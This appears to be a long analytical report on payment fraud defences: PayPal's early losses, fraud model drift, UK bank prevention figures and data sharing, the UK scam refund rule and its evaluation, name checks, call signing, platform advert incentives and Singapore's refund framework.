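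PayPal's early 2002 share prospectus shows how much the company set aside for losses each quarter. These sums cover disputes with sellers and empty bank accounts as well as fraud.

| Quarter | Set aside ($m) | Basis points of payments |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2000 | 2.6 | 104 |
| July–September 2000 | 5.1 | 121 |
| October–December 2000 | 3.3 | 61 |
| January–March 2001 | 3.1 | 48 |
| April–June 2001 | 2.4 | 33 |
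| July–September 2001 | 4.2 | 45 |
| October–December 2001 | 5.1 | 42 |

The loss rate halved in three months and fell by nearly 75% in nine months. Much of the peak came from a wave of stolen-card fraud between July and October 2000, which cost $5.7m before recoveries.

PayPal's founders remember much larger losses. In Stanford eCorner's *Coping with Fraud* (2004), a recorded talk, they say the company was losing about $12m a month to fraud in June 2000. Sequoia Capital, a PayPal investor, puts the figure at $10m a month in *PayPal*. Both figures are too high to fit the prospectus, which shows that PayPal set aside only $11.0m for all of 2000. The founders may have been thinking of total losses, which were roughly $10m a month that spring before non-cash charges. The peak fraud rate they remember, "well above 1%", does fit the accounts.

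PayPal built software called Igor, which flagged suspicious behaviour for staff. It also added CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to stop software from opening accounts. To check that customers controlled their bank accounts, it made tiny deposits and asked for the amounts, and it limited how much new users could send before they passed this check. These measures overlapped, so it is hard to say how much of the fall came from scoring. The sending limit probably mattered too. PayPal raised it from $250 to $1,000 in June 2001, and the loss rate rose from 33 to 45 basis points in the next quarter.

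The fast response also hurt honest customers. According to an account quoted by Boing Boing (2001), early versions of Igor led employees to freeze many legitimate accounts. Customers couldn't get through by phone and complained to the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. PayPal narrowed Igor's targets and increased its customer service staff from 234 to 418 during 2001.

PayPal is not a typical case, since we know about it partly because it survived. According to its prospectus, several competitors had closed or cut back, largely because of similar fraud. We also can't measure PayPal's effect lag, because there is no reliable loss rate from before the wave. The founders recall having no chargebacks in their first six months, probably because card disputes take months to arrive. By January 2004 they put the fraud rate at about 27 basis points.

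### How quickly a model goes out of date

A fraud model gets worse as criminals change their methods and customers change their habits. In announcing a new version of its fraud system, Stripe said that it trains and tests new models every day (Finextra, *Stripe boosts fraud prevention with Radar 2.0*). According to *When to Retrain* (2026), most teams retrain on a fixed schedule, when an alarm goes off or when somebody notices a problem. The old model keeps scoring payments until its replacement is ready.

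Some models are also slow to retrain. Stripe's *How we built it* explains that one component of an earlier model limited how often the company could update it. Simply removing that component would have reduced the share of fraud the model caught by 1.5 per cent, which Stripe's engineers considered unacceptable, so they redesigned the model.

*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) measured the decline over four successive periods. It used the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent) with recall R (the share of fraudulent payments that the model flags):

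F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Without retraining, the model's F1 score fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Retrained models scored 6.4 to 9.5 per cent higher than the original, but they got worse too. Part of the decline may have come from the data, because fraud dropped from 3.49 to 3.13 per cent of payments when performance fell most. The model also detected unusual payments in general, so the performance of one trained on confirmed fraud, as Falcon was, might decline less or more.

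Daily retraining is also limited because the newest fraud is missing from the training data until somebody reports it. According to UK Finance, investment and romance scams sometimes go unreported for years. When a bank refuses a payment, it may never find out whether the payment was legitimate, so it can't easily correct its mistakes.

### The banks' 70p figure

British banks say they stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025. UK Finance doesn't define "attempted" in its annual report, but its figures fit a simple formula:

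share stopped = prevented fraud / (prevented fraud + losses)

For 2025 this is £1,681m / (£1,681m + £703m), or 70 per cent. The formula also closely matches the 61.5p for 2022 and 64p for 2023 in Which?'s *Fraudsters stole £1.17bn from victims in 2023*. Applied to other years, it shows only modest progress over a decade:

| Year | 2016 | 2017 | 2019 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
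| Prevented (£m) | 1,388 | 1,458 | 1,827 | 1,168 | 1,510 | 1,681 |
| Lost (£m) | 769 | 731 | 825 | 727 | 744 | 703 |
| Share stopped | 64% | 67% | 69% | 62% | 67% | 70% |

Losses are fairly easy to count because a customer is missing money, but prevented fraud depends on what would have happened otherwise. If a thief tries to buy the same £900 laptop at three shops and the bank refuses each time, it could record £900 or £2,700 of prevented fraud. If the bank wrongly refuses an honest customer who never calls to complain, it might count that purchase as well. UK Finance gives its members common definitions and checks their figures for plausibility, but it doesn't publish the rules for cases like these.

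The percentage of fraud stopped can also rise without making anybody safer. Suppose banks stop £1,400m of fraud and lose £700m, a rate of 67 per cent. If criminals then try another £233m of payments with cancelled cards, all of them fail and the rate rises to 70 per cent, although losses stay the same. Cheques had a similar effect in 2019, when banks reported stopping £551m of cheque fraud, far more than in other years. Without cheques, the rate that year was 62 per cent instead of 69.

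The figure covers every defence against unauthorised fraud, including chips and passcodes, so it doesn't measure scoring alone. It also leaves out APP scams, for which UK Finance publishes losses but no total for prevented fraud.

### When the real customer makes the payment

When a deceived customer pays from their own phone, many of the clues that expose a thief are missing, and the payment itself may not look unusual. UK Finance says that investment scams often start with small payments, which make the later, larger ones harder to recognise as fraud. Romance scams involved an average of 9.7 payments per case in 2025. Scams on businesses are also hard to spot, because a large payment to a criminal doesn't stand out at a company that regularly pays large invoices.

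Even when the score is high, the bank has to persuade the customer. Someone who trusts the person they are paying may ignore a warning on the screen. Staff at British banks described having to talk to customers directly to "break the spell".

The receiving bank often has better evidence of fraud than the sending bank. A new account that takes in £2,000 from each of several strangers and immediately sends the money on looks like a mule account, even if each payment looked normal to the bank that sent it. This is the main argument for banks sharing data before a payment goes through.

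### Why British banks still share so little data

In 2023 Pay.UK, which operates Faster Payments, began a pilot to test how much sharing data would improve fraud detection. Visa, Synectics Solutions and Featurespace each built models from several banks' past payments. *Pay.UK's fraud detection pilot exceeds expectations* (2024) reports that the models detected 40 per cent more fraud on average, with five false alarms for each fraud caught. Pay.UK estimated that such a service would detect more than £112m of fraud a year.

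That estimate came from past payments, so no bank had to act on a warning in time or persuade a customer to stop. The 40 per cent is also a relative increase, so the share of fraud detected could have risen from 50 to 70 per cent, or from 5 to 7 per cent.

More than two years after the pilot, banks still had no shared service of this kind. Pay.UK had developed a standard for the data banks should exchange, then changed the design after consulting the industry. Under the new plan, described in *Enhanced Data Exchange (EDEx)*, the sending and receiving banks would swap specified information before each payment. Pay.UK was asking firms for views on the design in autumn 2025. In July 2026, its response to the *PSR's evaluation of APP fraud reimbursement* still described the exchange as a future development.

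Firms told Frontier Economics that progress was slow because the data is valuable only once many banks take part, smaller firms pay more relative to what they gain, and efforts to make sharing compulsory have stalled.

The first reason is that, as with chip cards and terminals, joining is of little use to a bank until others join. If member banks handle a share s of transfers, and their customers pay customers of other banks in proportion to those banks' size, the sending and receiving banks both belong to the exchange in only s² of transfers. With half the market, the exchange covers a quarter of transfers, and with 90 per cent it covers 81 per cent. Each bank therefore has a reason to wait for the others. A small bank also has to build much the same connection as a large one, but has fewer payments to protect.

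HNC avoided much of this problem in the 1990s. Each bank sent its data to HNC and got back a model that worked on its own customers' payments, whether or not other banks joined. Stripe has a similar advantage because it processes payments for many merchants. Stripe says a card that is new to one merchant has an 89 per cent chance of having already appeared elsewhere on its network.

British banks share some information voluntarily, much of it after a fraud has happened. One system lets a victim's bank alert the bank that received the money, which can then try to freeze it. UK Finance says its members shared more than 929,000 intelligence records in 2025, and that this saved £4.9m. That is far less than the £1.68bn of fraud that banks say they prevented, though some benefits of shared intelligence are hard to count. In March 2025, banks, technology companies and phone companies pledged to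 share more, according to PYMNTS's *UK Banks Agree to Improve Data-Sharing in Anti-Fraud Battle*.

### Signals from phone networks

Scam Signal, a British service developed by phone companies and banks, gives banks information from the phone network while a customer is making a payment. A bank's own records don't show that a customer is on the phone to a stranger while sending £2,000, but phone companies can see that a call is in progress. The bank can add this information to its fraud score and then delay the payment or call the customer.

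Vodafone led the early development of Scam Signal. *Mobile and Banking Industries Join Forces to Fight Fraud*, published by the phone operators' trade body GSMA, reports that a three-month pilot improved scam detection by 30 per cent at one large bank. By December 2025, three of the four main British networks offered the service, covering 85 per cent of mobile users. GSMA's *Scam Signal API* (2025) reports improvements of up to 40 per cent and three false alarms for each fraud caught. These results come from the organisations promoting the service, and "up to" means some banks or types of payment saw smaller gains.

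Scam Signal needed fewer participants than the exchange between banks. Because there are only a few large mobile networks, a bank can cover most of its customers through a handful of agreements, and it benefits even if no other bank joins. But the service is most useful against scams that involve a phone call. The share of APP losses from scams that began by phone or text fell from 45 per cent in 2022 to 28 per cent in 2025, according to UK Finance. Two thirds of cases in 2025 began online, and victims of those scams may never speak to the criminal by phone.

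## Refunds and name checks for scam bank transfers

For the first decade of instant transfers in Britain, customers usually bore the loss when their bank's checks missed a scam and they sent the money. Someone who paid £2,000 by card for a sofa that never arrived could ask for a chargeback. Faster Payments, the instant transfer system, had no equivalent, and no network contract obliged the receiving bank to return the money.

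UK law entitled customers to refunds for payments they had not authorised, but scam victims had authorised theirs. The law also treated a transfer as correct if the money reached the account number the customer typed, even if the name on the account did not match the one the customer gave. Fiona Philipp sued Barclays after a fraudster persuaded her and her husband to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. In July 2023 the UK Supreme Court ruled that a bank must normally carry out a customer's clear instructions and has no duty to check whether they are wise.

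### From complaint to rule

Britain took seven years to move from a formal complaint about these scams to a binding rule on refunds:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | Which? makes a "super-complaint", which regulators have to answer |
| May 2019 | Banks and consumer groups launch a voluntary refund code |
| 2020 | The largest banks introduce name checks |
| June 2023 | Parliament requires the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) to make refunds compulsory |
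| December 2023 | The PSR finalises the rule |
| 7 October 2024 | The rule takes effect |

Some accounts date name checks to 2019, probably because the PSR ordered them that year.

The voluntary code helped many victims. By 2022 it covered about 90 per cent of relevant transfers. According to Frontier Economics, its members refunded 68 per cent of the money their customers lost to APP scams in 2023, while firms outside the code refunded 17 per cent. The lower figure excludes TSB, which had its own refund guarantee. But members applied the code very differently. The PSR's *2024 APP scam performance data* (2026) shows that in the months before the compulsory rule, Nationwide refunded 85 per cent of its customers' losses and Lloyds 49 per cent.

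The decision lag was a little over seven years, counted from the Which? super-complaint. This is a minimum, because the scams were already common when Which? complained. The rollout lag was under ten months, because the rule covered every eligible transfer from its first day. The effect lag is unknown, and measuring it would require comparable loss figures from before 2020.

### How the refund rule divides a loss

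Suppose a caller posing as the bank persuades a customer to send £2,000 to a "safe" account. The customer reports the scam to their own bank, which must alert the receiving bank within two hours. The sending bank assesses the claim and normally has five business days to pay the refund. It can pause this period to ask for more information, but it must close the claim by the 35th business day. It then collects half the refund from the receiving bank, so each bank pays £1,000. If the loss were £100,000, the customer would be entitled to the maximum refund of £85,000, and each bank would pay £42,500. These figures exclude the excess of up to £100 that the sending bank can deduct.

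The PSR proposed a cap of £415,000 and cut it to £85,000 shortly before the rule began. The change has affected few people so far. Frontier Economics counted 108 reimbursable claims above the cap in the first year, with £8.2m of losses beyond it. Banks voluntarily refunded £2.9m of that. The higher cap would have covered another £4.9m, far less than the £30m a year the PSR had expected. However, large investment scams take the longest to discover, so losses above the cap will probably grow.

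A bank can refuse a refund if the customer was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a clear warning or refusing to answer reasonable questions. It cannot use this exception, or deduct the excess, if the customer was vulnerable in a way that affected their ability to protect themselves. The rule does not cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, transfers between accounts at the same bank, payments to another account the customer controls, or ordinary disputes with a genuine trader.

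Customers must claim within 13 months of their last payment to the criminal. This limit could exclude many victims of investment scams, who often take longer to report. An evaluation of the first year could not measure that effect.

Making the receiving firm pay was the biggest change, because such firms generally paid nothing under the voluntary code. Some firms had received far more scam money than others. According to the PSR, in 2024, before the rule began, scams accounted for £3,132 of every £1m that customers of Prepay Technologies received, compared with £67 at NatWest's group. Firms outside the 14 largest banking groups received 34 per cent of the scam money but only 19 per cent of consumer transfers by value.

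One firm outside the old code told Frontier Economics that the new liability had led its chief executive to order a review of its scam controls. The firm added machine-learning models, held risky payments for review and monitored incoming money more closely. Its losses were about half what it had forecast, but a forecast is a weak baseline.

### Which scams a name check can stop

Suppose a homebuyer gets an email that seems to come from their solicitor, with new account details for the deposit. The account belongs to a money mule. When the buyer enters the solicitor's name with those details, Confirmation of Payee, the name check in their banking app, warns them that the names don't match.

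Suppose the same person invests in a fake fund called Alpine Growth, and the criminals have opened an account in that name. When the customer types the name, the app reports a match. The check has worked correctly, but it doesn't verify that the fund is real, and the match may even have made the scam more convincing.

In the first four rows of UK Finance's loss figures, a criminal diverts money meant for somebody else. In the last four, the money reaches the intended recipient, who is dishonest.

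| Losses (£m) | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redirected invoices | 68.8 | 56.7 | 50.3 | 43.1 | 41.3 |
| Impersonation of a company's chief executive | 4.8 | 12.7 | 11.6 | 11.9 | 5.6 |
| Impersonation of a bank or the police | 90.9 | 137.3 | 78.9 | 67.9 | 55.5 |
| Other impersonation | 55.8 | 77.5 | 57.3 | 37.2 | 36.9 |
| Investment | 109.4 | 171.7 | 107.8 | 158.1 | 221.5 |
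| Purchase | 51.1 | 64.1 | 85.9 | 98.7 | 118.1 |
| Advance fee | 22.2 | 32.1 | 31.3 | 35.3 | 58.4 |
| Romance | 17.8 | 30.9 | 36.5 | 31.8 | 39.2 |

Losses from diverted payments fell from £284m in 2021 to £139m in 2025. Over the same period, losses to dishonest recipients rose from £299m to £437m, and losses from all four types of this fraud reached their highest level on record.

Name checks probably contributed to the fall, but the timing suggests that they were not the only cause. The banks that introduced them in 2020 handled about 90 per cent of transfers, yet losses from diverted payments rose by 29 per cent in 2021. A criminal can prepare the victim for a mismatch, or persuade them to type the mule's name. Redirected invoices are probably the best test of name checks, because the victim usually has a specific payee in mind. Those cases fell by about half, from 4,721 in 2020 to 2,305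 in 2025.

Banks also introduced other defences against impersonation. One added new detection rules and an indicator in its app that shows customers whether the bank is really calling them. It told Frontier Economics that reports of bank impersonation scams had since fallen by more than 70 per cent. Some criminals may have switched to fake investments and goods, which would explain part of the fall in impersonation scams and part of the rise in investment and purchase scams.

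### Did the refund rule reduce fraud?

For its evaluation of the rule, published in July 2026, Frontier Economics requested data from 23 firms and calculated trends from 19 of them, which handle 95 per cent of Faster Payments. It compared losses between April and December 2023 with those in the year from October 2024, and treated the months in between as a transition. Its model can be written as:

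losses in a month = α + β₁T + β₂P + summer adjustments + error

T equals 1 in the transition months and P equals 1 from October 2024 onwards; both are otherwise 0. The baseline, α, is the average monthly loss in 2023 after adjusting for the summer, when losses peak. The estimate of β₂ is −£6.1m, which means monthly losses were about 21 per cent below the baseline, a reduction of £73m a year. Other reasonable choices for the transition and summer adjustments give monthly falls of between £5.5m and £7.7m.

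Losses per £1m transferred fell further, by 36 per cent, because people were also sending more money.

Without a control group, the model cannot separate the rule's effect from other changes. In October 2024, name checks also expanded and a law began letting banks hold suspicious payments for longer. Losses were already falling before then. At the 14 largest banking groups, they dropped from £389m in 2022 to £341m in 2023, before the PSR had finalised the rule. In the first half of 2024 they were 18 per cent lower than a year earlier, according to the PSR. Banks preparing for the rule could explain the 2024 fall, but this explains the 2023 fall less convincingly.

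Frontier Economics considers £73m a conservative estimate, because growth in online payments and criminals' use of AI would probably have increased losses without the rule. That may be true, but losses were already falling before the rule. Better evidence for the rule's effect is that firms outside the old code, which faced the largest new costs, were more likely to report major new investment in fraud prevention. The rule probably reduced fraud, but £73m is the total fall in losses, including any part the rule didn't cause.

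At the old refund rate, victims would have borne £34m of that £73m and banks would have refunded the other £39m. But banks also refunded a larger share of the remaining losses, which added about £39m to their refunds and left the total unchanged. Their other costs rose by an estimated £44m to £56m a year, mostly for fraud detection and prevention, with £13m to £14m for handling claims, reporting and other administration.

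The PSR also tried to shame firms into improving. In October 2023 it began publishing the largest banks' refund and fraud rates, along with figures for some smaller firms that received a lot of scam money. Publishing the data had little direct effect. Most firms mentioned it to the evaluators only when asked, and there was no clear sign that customers had left the worst performers. Firms used the figures mainly to compare themselves with competitors, although a few smaller ones may have felt more pressure from regulators or the press.

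### Why UK Finance reported a rise

UK Finance reported that APP losses rose by 19 per cent in 2025, which seems to contradict the evaluation. UK Finance's figures cover more than the evaluation does, but that explains almost none of the conflict, because losses rose by 20 per cent in the UK Finance series closest to the evaluation's definition.

Investment scams account for £63m of the £92m net increase, and many of those reported in 2025 began before the rule. But losses excluding investment scams still rose by 9 per cent.

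The choice between claim dates and payment dates matters most. When Frontier Economics sorted its own data by claim date, losses were 20 per cent higher in the second half of 2025 than in the second half of 2023. UK Finance's figures, excluding investment scams, rose by 21 per cent, so both sources show that claims rose.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Frontier Economics had no claims data for the last three months of 2025, so it assumed claims stayed at their July to September level, although scam losses peak in summer. The main result also averages a full year, which can hide a change towards the end. Victims made 44,600 scam payments in June 2025, more than in any month of 2023, although the increase was mostly in small purchases. Losses may therefore have fallen around the time the rule began and then started to rise again. Data on payments made after September 2025 would help test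 this.

### Why there are three refund rates

Official sources report that banks refund 65, 88 or 97 per cent of losses under the rule. The first two figures differ mainly because they divide refunds by different totals, and the same is probably true of the third. An invented example shows how all three could be correct. Suppose victims lose £1,000 to scams and banks refund £650:

| What counts as a loss | Total | Refund rate |
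|---|---|---|
| All confirmed APP scams | £1,000 | 65% |
| Only claims the bank accepts at least in part | £740 | 88% |
| Only money the rule requires banks to refund | £670 | 97% |

Frontier Economics uses the first method and gets 65 per cent, up from 54 per cent before the rule. Its total includes losses above the cap and, for many firms, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges that the rule doesn't cover.

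The PSR (2026) uses the second method, which gives 88 per cent, or £316m, for the first 18 months. Its total leaves out claims that banks reject completely, but includes the excess and losses above the cap on accepted claims. The 97 per cent comes from a PSR statement welcoming the evaluation. The PSR doesn't explain the calculation there, so the last row of the table is a guess. The guess is at least plausible because the average refund is only about £1,000, so a £100 excess would be a noticeable share of many claims.

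The first rate is the best guide to how much victims get back overall, but it depends on how banks classify claims. For every £100 of confirmed scam losses, banks reject claims worth another £16 as ordinary disputes with traders, and neither the 65 nor the 88 per cent figure includes that money. Classifying a claim can require judgement, for example about whether a builder who did bad work also committed fraud.

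Refunds still depend on where the customer banks. Firms refunded between 21 and 94 per cent of losses in 2025, although recording errors may explain some of the gap. Former members of the voluntary code refunded 73 per cent on average, compared with 35 per cent at other firms. One firm rejected 28 per cent of claims by value because it thought customers had been too careless, while most large firms rejected less than 1 per cent for that reason. The PSR promised to consult before the end of 2026 on applying the rule more consistently.

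### Careless customers, market exits and displacement

Many banks feared that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless. One told the evaluators that people would stop checking strangers who sell expensive trainers online, because the bank would cover the loss. There is little sign of this so far. The PSR says banks have rejected about 3 per cent of claims because the customer took too little care. This is weak evidence, since banks must prove gross negligence and there are no comparable figures from before the rule.

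Purchase scams provide a better test of whether refunds make customers careless, because banks expected carelessness to show up there first and victims usually discover these scams quickly. The number of cases rose by 34 per cent in 2023, 7 per cent in 2024 and 5 per cent in 2025, according to UK Finance. If refunds had made shoppers much more careless, growth should have sped up. In a January 2025 survey, only 24 per cent of respondents had heard of the refund rule, so the rest could not have been responding to it. About half of recent victims had not tried to get their money back.

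False claims are a more credible concern. At 18 firms, suspected cases rose from about 1,500 to 2,600 a quarter. A few medium-sized and large firms outside the old code accounted for the whole increase, and the sums involved rose only from £2.4m to £2.8m. Banks have confirmed very few of these cases, but they say false claims are hard to prove in the time allowed.

The predicted wave of firms leaving the market has not happened. For most firms in the evaluation, annual refund costs fell or rose by less than 0.5 per cent of revenue. Three had larger increases, one of them equal to 2.6 per cent of revenue. Refund costs could still discourage new firms from entering or lead existing ones to drop risky customers, and one year is too short to rule that out.

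The most serious of these objections is that the fraud may have moved abroad. Losses on personal payments abroad were stable from 2020 to 2023, then rose by £39m in two years. The timing fits scammers moving away from British accounts once receiving firms became liable. Even if the rule caused the entire increase, it would offset only about half of the £73m fall in domestic losses.

The rise in losses on payments to cryptocurrency exchanges is harder to interpret. It began before the PSR finalised the rule, and these losses have fallen slightly since the rule took effect. Many firms also include these payments in the data behind the £73m estimate, so subtracting the whole increase would count much of it twice.

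The rule also excludes transfers between accounts at the same bank. Scam payments of this kind rose from 1,646 in 2023 to 17,959 in 2025, although they cost only £9.2m. The total cost of unauthorised fraud was about the same in 2025 as in 2023, so criminals do not seem to have moved back to it on a large scale.

### Refund rules in Europe and the United States

British victims have broader refund rights than those in the European Union or the United States. At the end of 2026, the main differences are:

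| | Britain | Euro area | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund right after a call from a fake bank | Yes, up to £85,000 | No general right yet | Usually none |
| Refund right after a fake investment | Yes, up to £85,000 | No general right | Usually none |
| Name check before a transfer | On almost all Faster Payments | Required since October 2025 | No general requirement |

EU law, like the older British rules, guarantees refunds mainly for unauthorised payments. Customers bore about 85 per cent of losses from transfer fraud in the European Economic Area in 2024, according to the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank. The EU has moved faster on name checks, which banks in the euro area have had to offer free since 9 October 2025. A bank that fails to make the check must refund the customer if the money goes to the wrong account as a result.

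In November 2025 the European Parliament and EU governments reached a provisional deal on a new Payment Services Regulation. A consumer deceived by someone posing as their bank would get a full refund after reporting the fraud to the police and the bank. Banks would also be liable for losses if they lacked adequate fraud prevention. The deal includes no general right to a refund for investment scams or online purchase scams, which are among the fastest-growing in Britain. Because of a transition period, the new rights cannot apply before 2027.

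In the United States, where Regulation E usually doesn't cover these scams, the payment network Zelle has required its member banks to refund victims of some impersonation scams since 2023. This is a private rule, and it doesn't cover all scams. A bill introduced in Congress in 2024 would have extended refund rights to deceived customers and divided the cost between the sending and receiving banks, much as Britain does. It expired without a vote when that Congress ended.

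US law also gives receiving banks little reason to check names on business transfers. Criminals tricked Studco, a building products company, into sending more than $550,000 to a Virginia credit union account in somebody else's name. Studco sued the credit union and won at trial, but a federal appeals court overturned the decision in March 2025. The court held that the credit union could rely on the account number alone unless it actually knew that the name on the transfer didn't match the account.

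## Anti-scam duties on phone companies and online platforms

A bank usually encounters a scam only when the victim is ready to pay, after the criminal has reached them through an advert, message or phone call that another company carried. According to UK Finance, 66 per cent of British APP cases in 2025 started online and 17 per cent started through phone networks. Online cases accounted for only 32 per cent of losses because many were small purchase scams, while phone cases accounted for 28 per cent. If these cases are typical of all APP fraud, the average loss was about £1,100 online and £3,800 by phone.

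The figures come from what victims told their banks, and victims don't always know where a scam began. The share of cases with no known origin rose from 1 per cent in 2022 to 11 per cent in 2025, which may explain much of the fall in the online share from 78 to 66 per cent. Excluding the unknown cases, the online share fell only from 79 to 74 per cent. "Online" is also a broad category, and Computer Weekly's *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud* attributes the whole 66 per cent to social media, which UK Finance's data do not show.

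UK Finance has a stake in these numbers because its members pay for refunds and it wants technology and phone companies to contribute money. Where a scam started also doesn't show who could have stopped it at the lowest cost.

Platforms reply that they already remove many scams. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, said in November 2025 that it had removed more than 134 million scam adverts that year, and that users' reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months. Platforms also want banks to share more information, and there is some evidence that this helps. UK Finance says that one major platform detected 30 per cent more fraudulent adverts in a test with shared intelligence. In November 2025 Britain's largest mobile networks voluntarily promised to stop overseas call centres from displaying fake British numbers within a year.

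### How a phone company signs a call

Phone networks traditionally passed on whatever number the caller's side supplied, so criminals can make a bank's real number appear on a victim's phone. This is called spoofing. Companies also use it legitimately, for example to display their main number on calls from every desk.

US phone companies must now sign calls on their internet-based networks under a standard called STIR/SHAKEN. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, sets out the process in *Call Authentication Trust Anchor; Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026). In a typical call:

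1. The caller's phone company decides how far it can vouch for the call. Level A means that it knows the customer and the customer's right to use the number. Level B means that it knows the customer but not whether they may use the number. Level C means that it knows neither, as with many calls from abroad.
2. The company puts the level, the time and both phone numbers into a short record and signs it with a private key.
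3. The record travels with the call through any companies in between.
4. The receiving company checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has changed the record, the check fails.
5. The receiving company can use the result, along with other clues, to label or block the call.

A phone company signs its calls with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. This lets thousands of phone companies check each other's calls without sharing secrets, whereas a payment chip and its issuer share one secret key. Approved bodies issue the certificates that link each public key to a company.

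The signature can travel only over internet-based phone networks, so it disappears if any company in the chain uses older equipment. If a call passes through n companies and each independently has a probability q of using modern equipment, the signature survives with probability qⁿ. With three companies and q = 0.8, that is about 51 per cent. *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*, published by TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, suggests that some phone companies route calls over older equipment to hide that they signed them.

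Even a valid level A signature proves only that a phone company vouches for the caller's right to use the number. A criminal can rent a number under a real company name, call a bank's customer and claim to be from the bank, and the phone company can correctly give that call level A. The signature doesn't show who is speaking, whether the voice is real or whether the story is true. It is more useful when a criminal displays the bank's own number, because the criminal's phone company shouldn't vouch for that. It also helps investigators trace calls to their source.

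### The long US rollout

The United States banned harmful spoofing long before it required phone companies to take technical measures against it. The Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which became law only in December 2010, prohibits spoofing with intent to defraud or cause harm. In December 2019 Congress passed the TRACED Act, ordering the FCC to require call signing. The FCC adopted its rule in March 2020 and gave large phone companies until 30 June 2021 to comply. Many smaller ones had until 2022 or 2023.

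It is unclear when criminals first used spoofing, but a commercial spoofing service opened in the United States in 2004. The decision lag from that date was about six years for the ban and more than 15 years for the signing rule.

The rollout has taken at least five more years. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that 54.8 per cent of the calls that reached the company's customers that month were signed, the highest share it has seen. But the three levels in its breakdown add up to only 47.5 per cent, and the company doesn't explain the gap, so it's unclear whether more than half of the calls were signed.

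Whether a call carries a signature depends heavily on the size of the phone companies involved. In the first half of 2025, 84 per cent of calls between the largest US carriers had one, compared with 21 per cent of calls involving smaller carriers, according to TNS (2025), which sells robocall protection. Comparable figures for 2023 were 85 and 17 per cent, so the gap had barely narrowed in two years.

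The signing levels contain useful information. In TransNexus's August 2026 data, robocalls (automated calls) made up 1.6 per cent of level A calls and 7.8 per cent of level C calls. But a careless or dishonest phone company can give its customers level A anyway. The ten companies with the highest share of robocalls among the calls they signed gave level A to 71 per cent of those calls.

There is less evidence that signing has reduced fraud. *TNS's Mind the STIR/SHAKEN Gap* (2023) reports that the seven largest carriers' share of unwanted robocalls fell from 8 to 2 per cent in a year, and attributes the fall to call signing. The callers may simply have moved to smaller carriers. Complaints about unwanted calls to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, fell by more than half between 2021 and 2024, while reported losses to scams that began with a phone call rose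 from about $690 million to $950 million. Signing may have reduced nuisance calls but done little to stop the calls that cost victims the most.

In May 2026 the FCC proposed stricter conditions for level A, tougher checks on companies that pass calls along, and an end to some exemptions. Britain's telecoms regulator, Ofcom, decided in February 2024 not to require call signing for the time being. It has focused instead on getting phone companies to block calls from abroad that display British numbers.

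### What a scam advert costs a platform

Platforms have a weaker financial reason than banks to stop scams, because they don't pay for the losses and may earn money from scammers' adverts. Reuters reported in November 2025, citing internal documents, that Meta had projected that about 10 per cent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and overly inclusive. According to Reuters, Meta banned advertisers only when its systems calculated at least a 95 per cent chance of fraud, and charged other suspicious advertisers more.

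The threshold for stopping a risky payment, c/(c + L), also applies to banning an advertiser. Here c is the cost to the platform of banning an honest advertiser, and L is the cost of missing a scammer. A threshold of 95 per cent implies that a wrongful ban costs the platform 19 times as much as a missed scammer.

Suppose those costs are £1,900 and £100. If the platform also had to pay £10,000 towards the victims' losses, the threshold would fall to 1,900/(1,900 + 10,100), or about 16 per cent. The platform would then ban many more scammers, which is the main argument for making platforms pay. But it would also ban more honest businesses, which is the main reason to set the amount carefully.

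Countries have reached very different answers. Suppose somebody sees an advert for a fake investment fund on a social network and transfers the equivalent of £2,000 to it:

| | Who bears the loss | What the platform risks | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The sending and receiving banks, half each | Fines, but no share of the refund | Refunds in force; advertising duties incomplete |
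| European Union | Usually the customer | Repaying a bank that gave a refund, if the platform ignored a warning about the advert | Not yet applicable |
| Singapore | Usually the customer | Fines | In force; stricter codes due by 31 January 2027 |
| Australia | Firms that broke their duties, or otherwise the customer | Fines and compensation | Most duties start on 31 March 2027 |

### Singapore: a narrow refund scheme and tougher platform rules

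Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework can require a phone company to refund a scam victim. It followed a wave of text messages in December 2021 in which criminals posed as the bank OCBC and stole S$13.7 million from about 790 customers. The authorities proposed the framework in October 2023, and it took effect on 16 December 2024, three years after the attack. Phishing is much older, so the full decision lag was longer.

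Phone companies in Singapore may accept texts that display a sender's name from authorised distributors only, and must block such texts from anyone else and scan all texts for known malicious links, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2024). Banks must send alerts and, since mid-2025, block or hold payments for 24 hours when somebody is rapidly emptying an account.

If a bank fails in its duties, it pays for the loss. If the bank complied but the phone company didn't, the phone company pays. If both complied, the customer has no right to a refund under the framework. Chambers and Partners' *Fintech 2026* (2026) calls this order a "waterfall".

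The framework covers only phishing scams in which the criminal makes the payment without the customer's consent. In 79 per cent of Singapore's scam cases in the first half of 2025, victims transferred the money themselves, according to the Monetary Authority of Singapore's *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026). Singapore Law Watch's *Financial institutions, telcos to be accountable to scam victims* (2024) puts phishing losses at S$13.3 million in the first half of 2024, less than 4 per cent of all scam losses. It also reports that, on the day the authorities confirmed the framework, all four phone companies said they already met their duties. The prospect of paying refunds therefore gave them little reason to do more.

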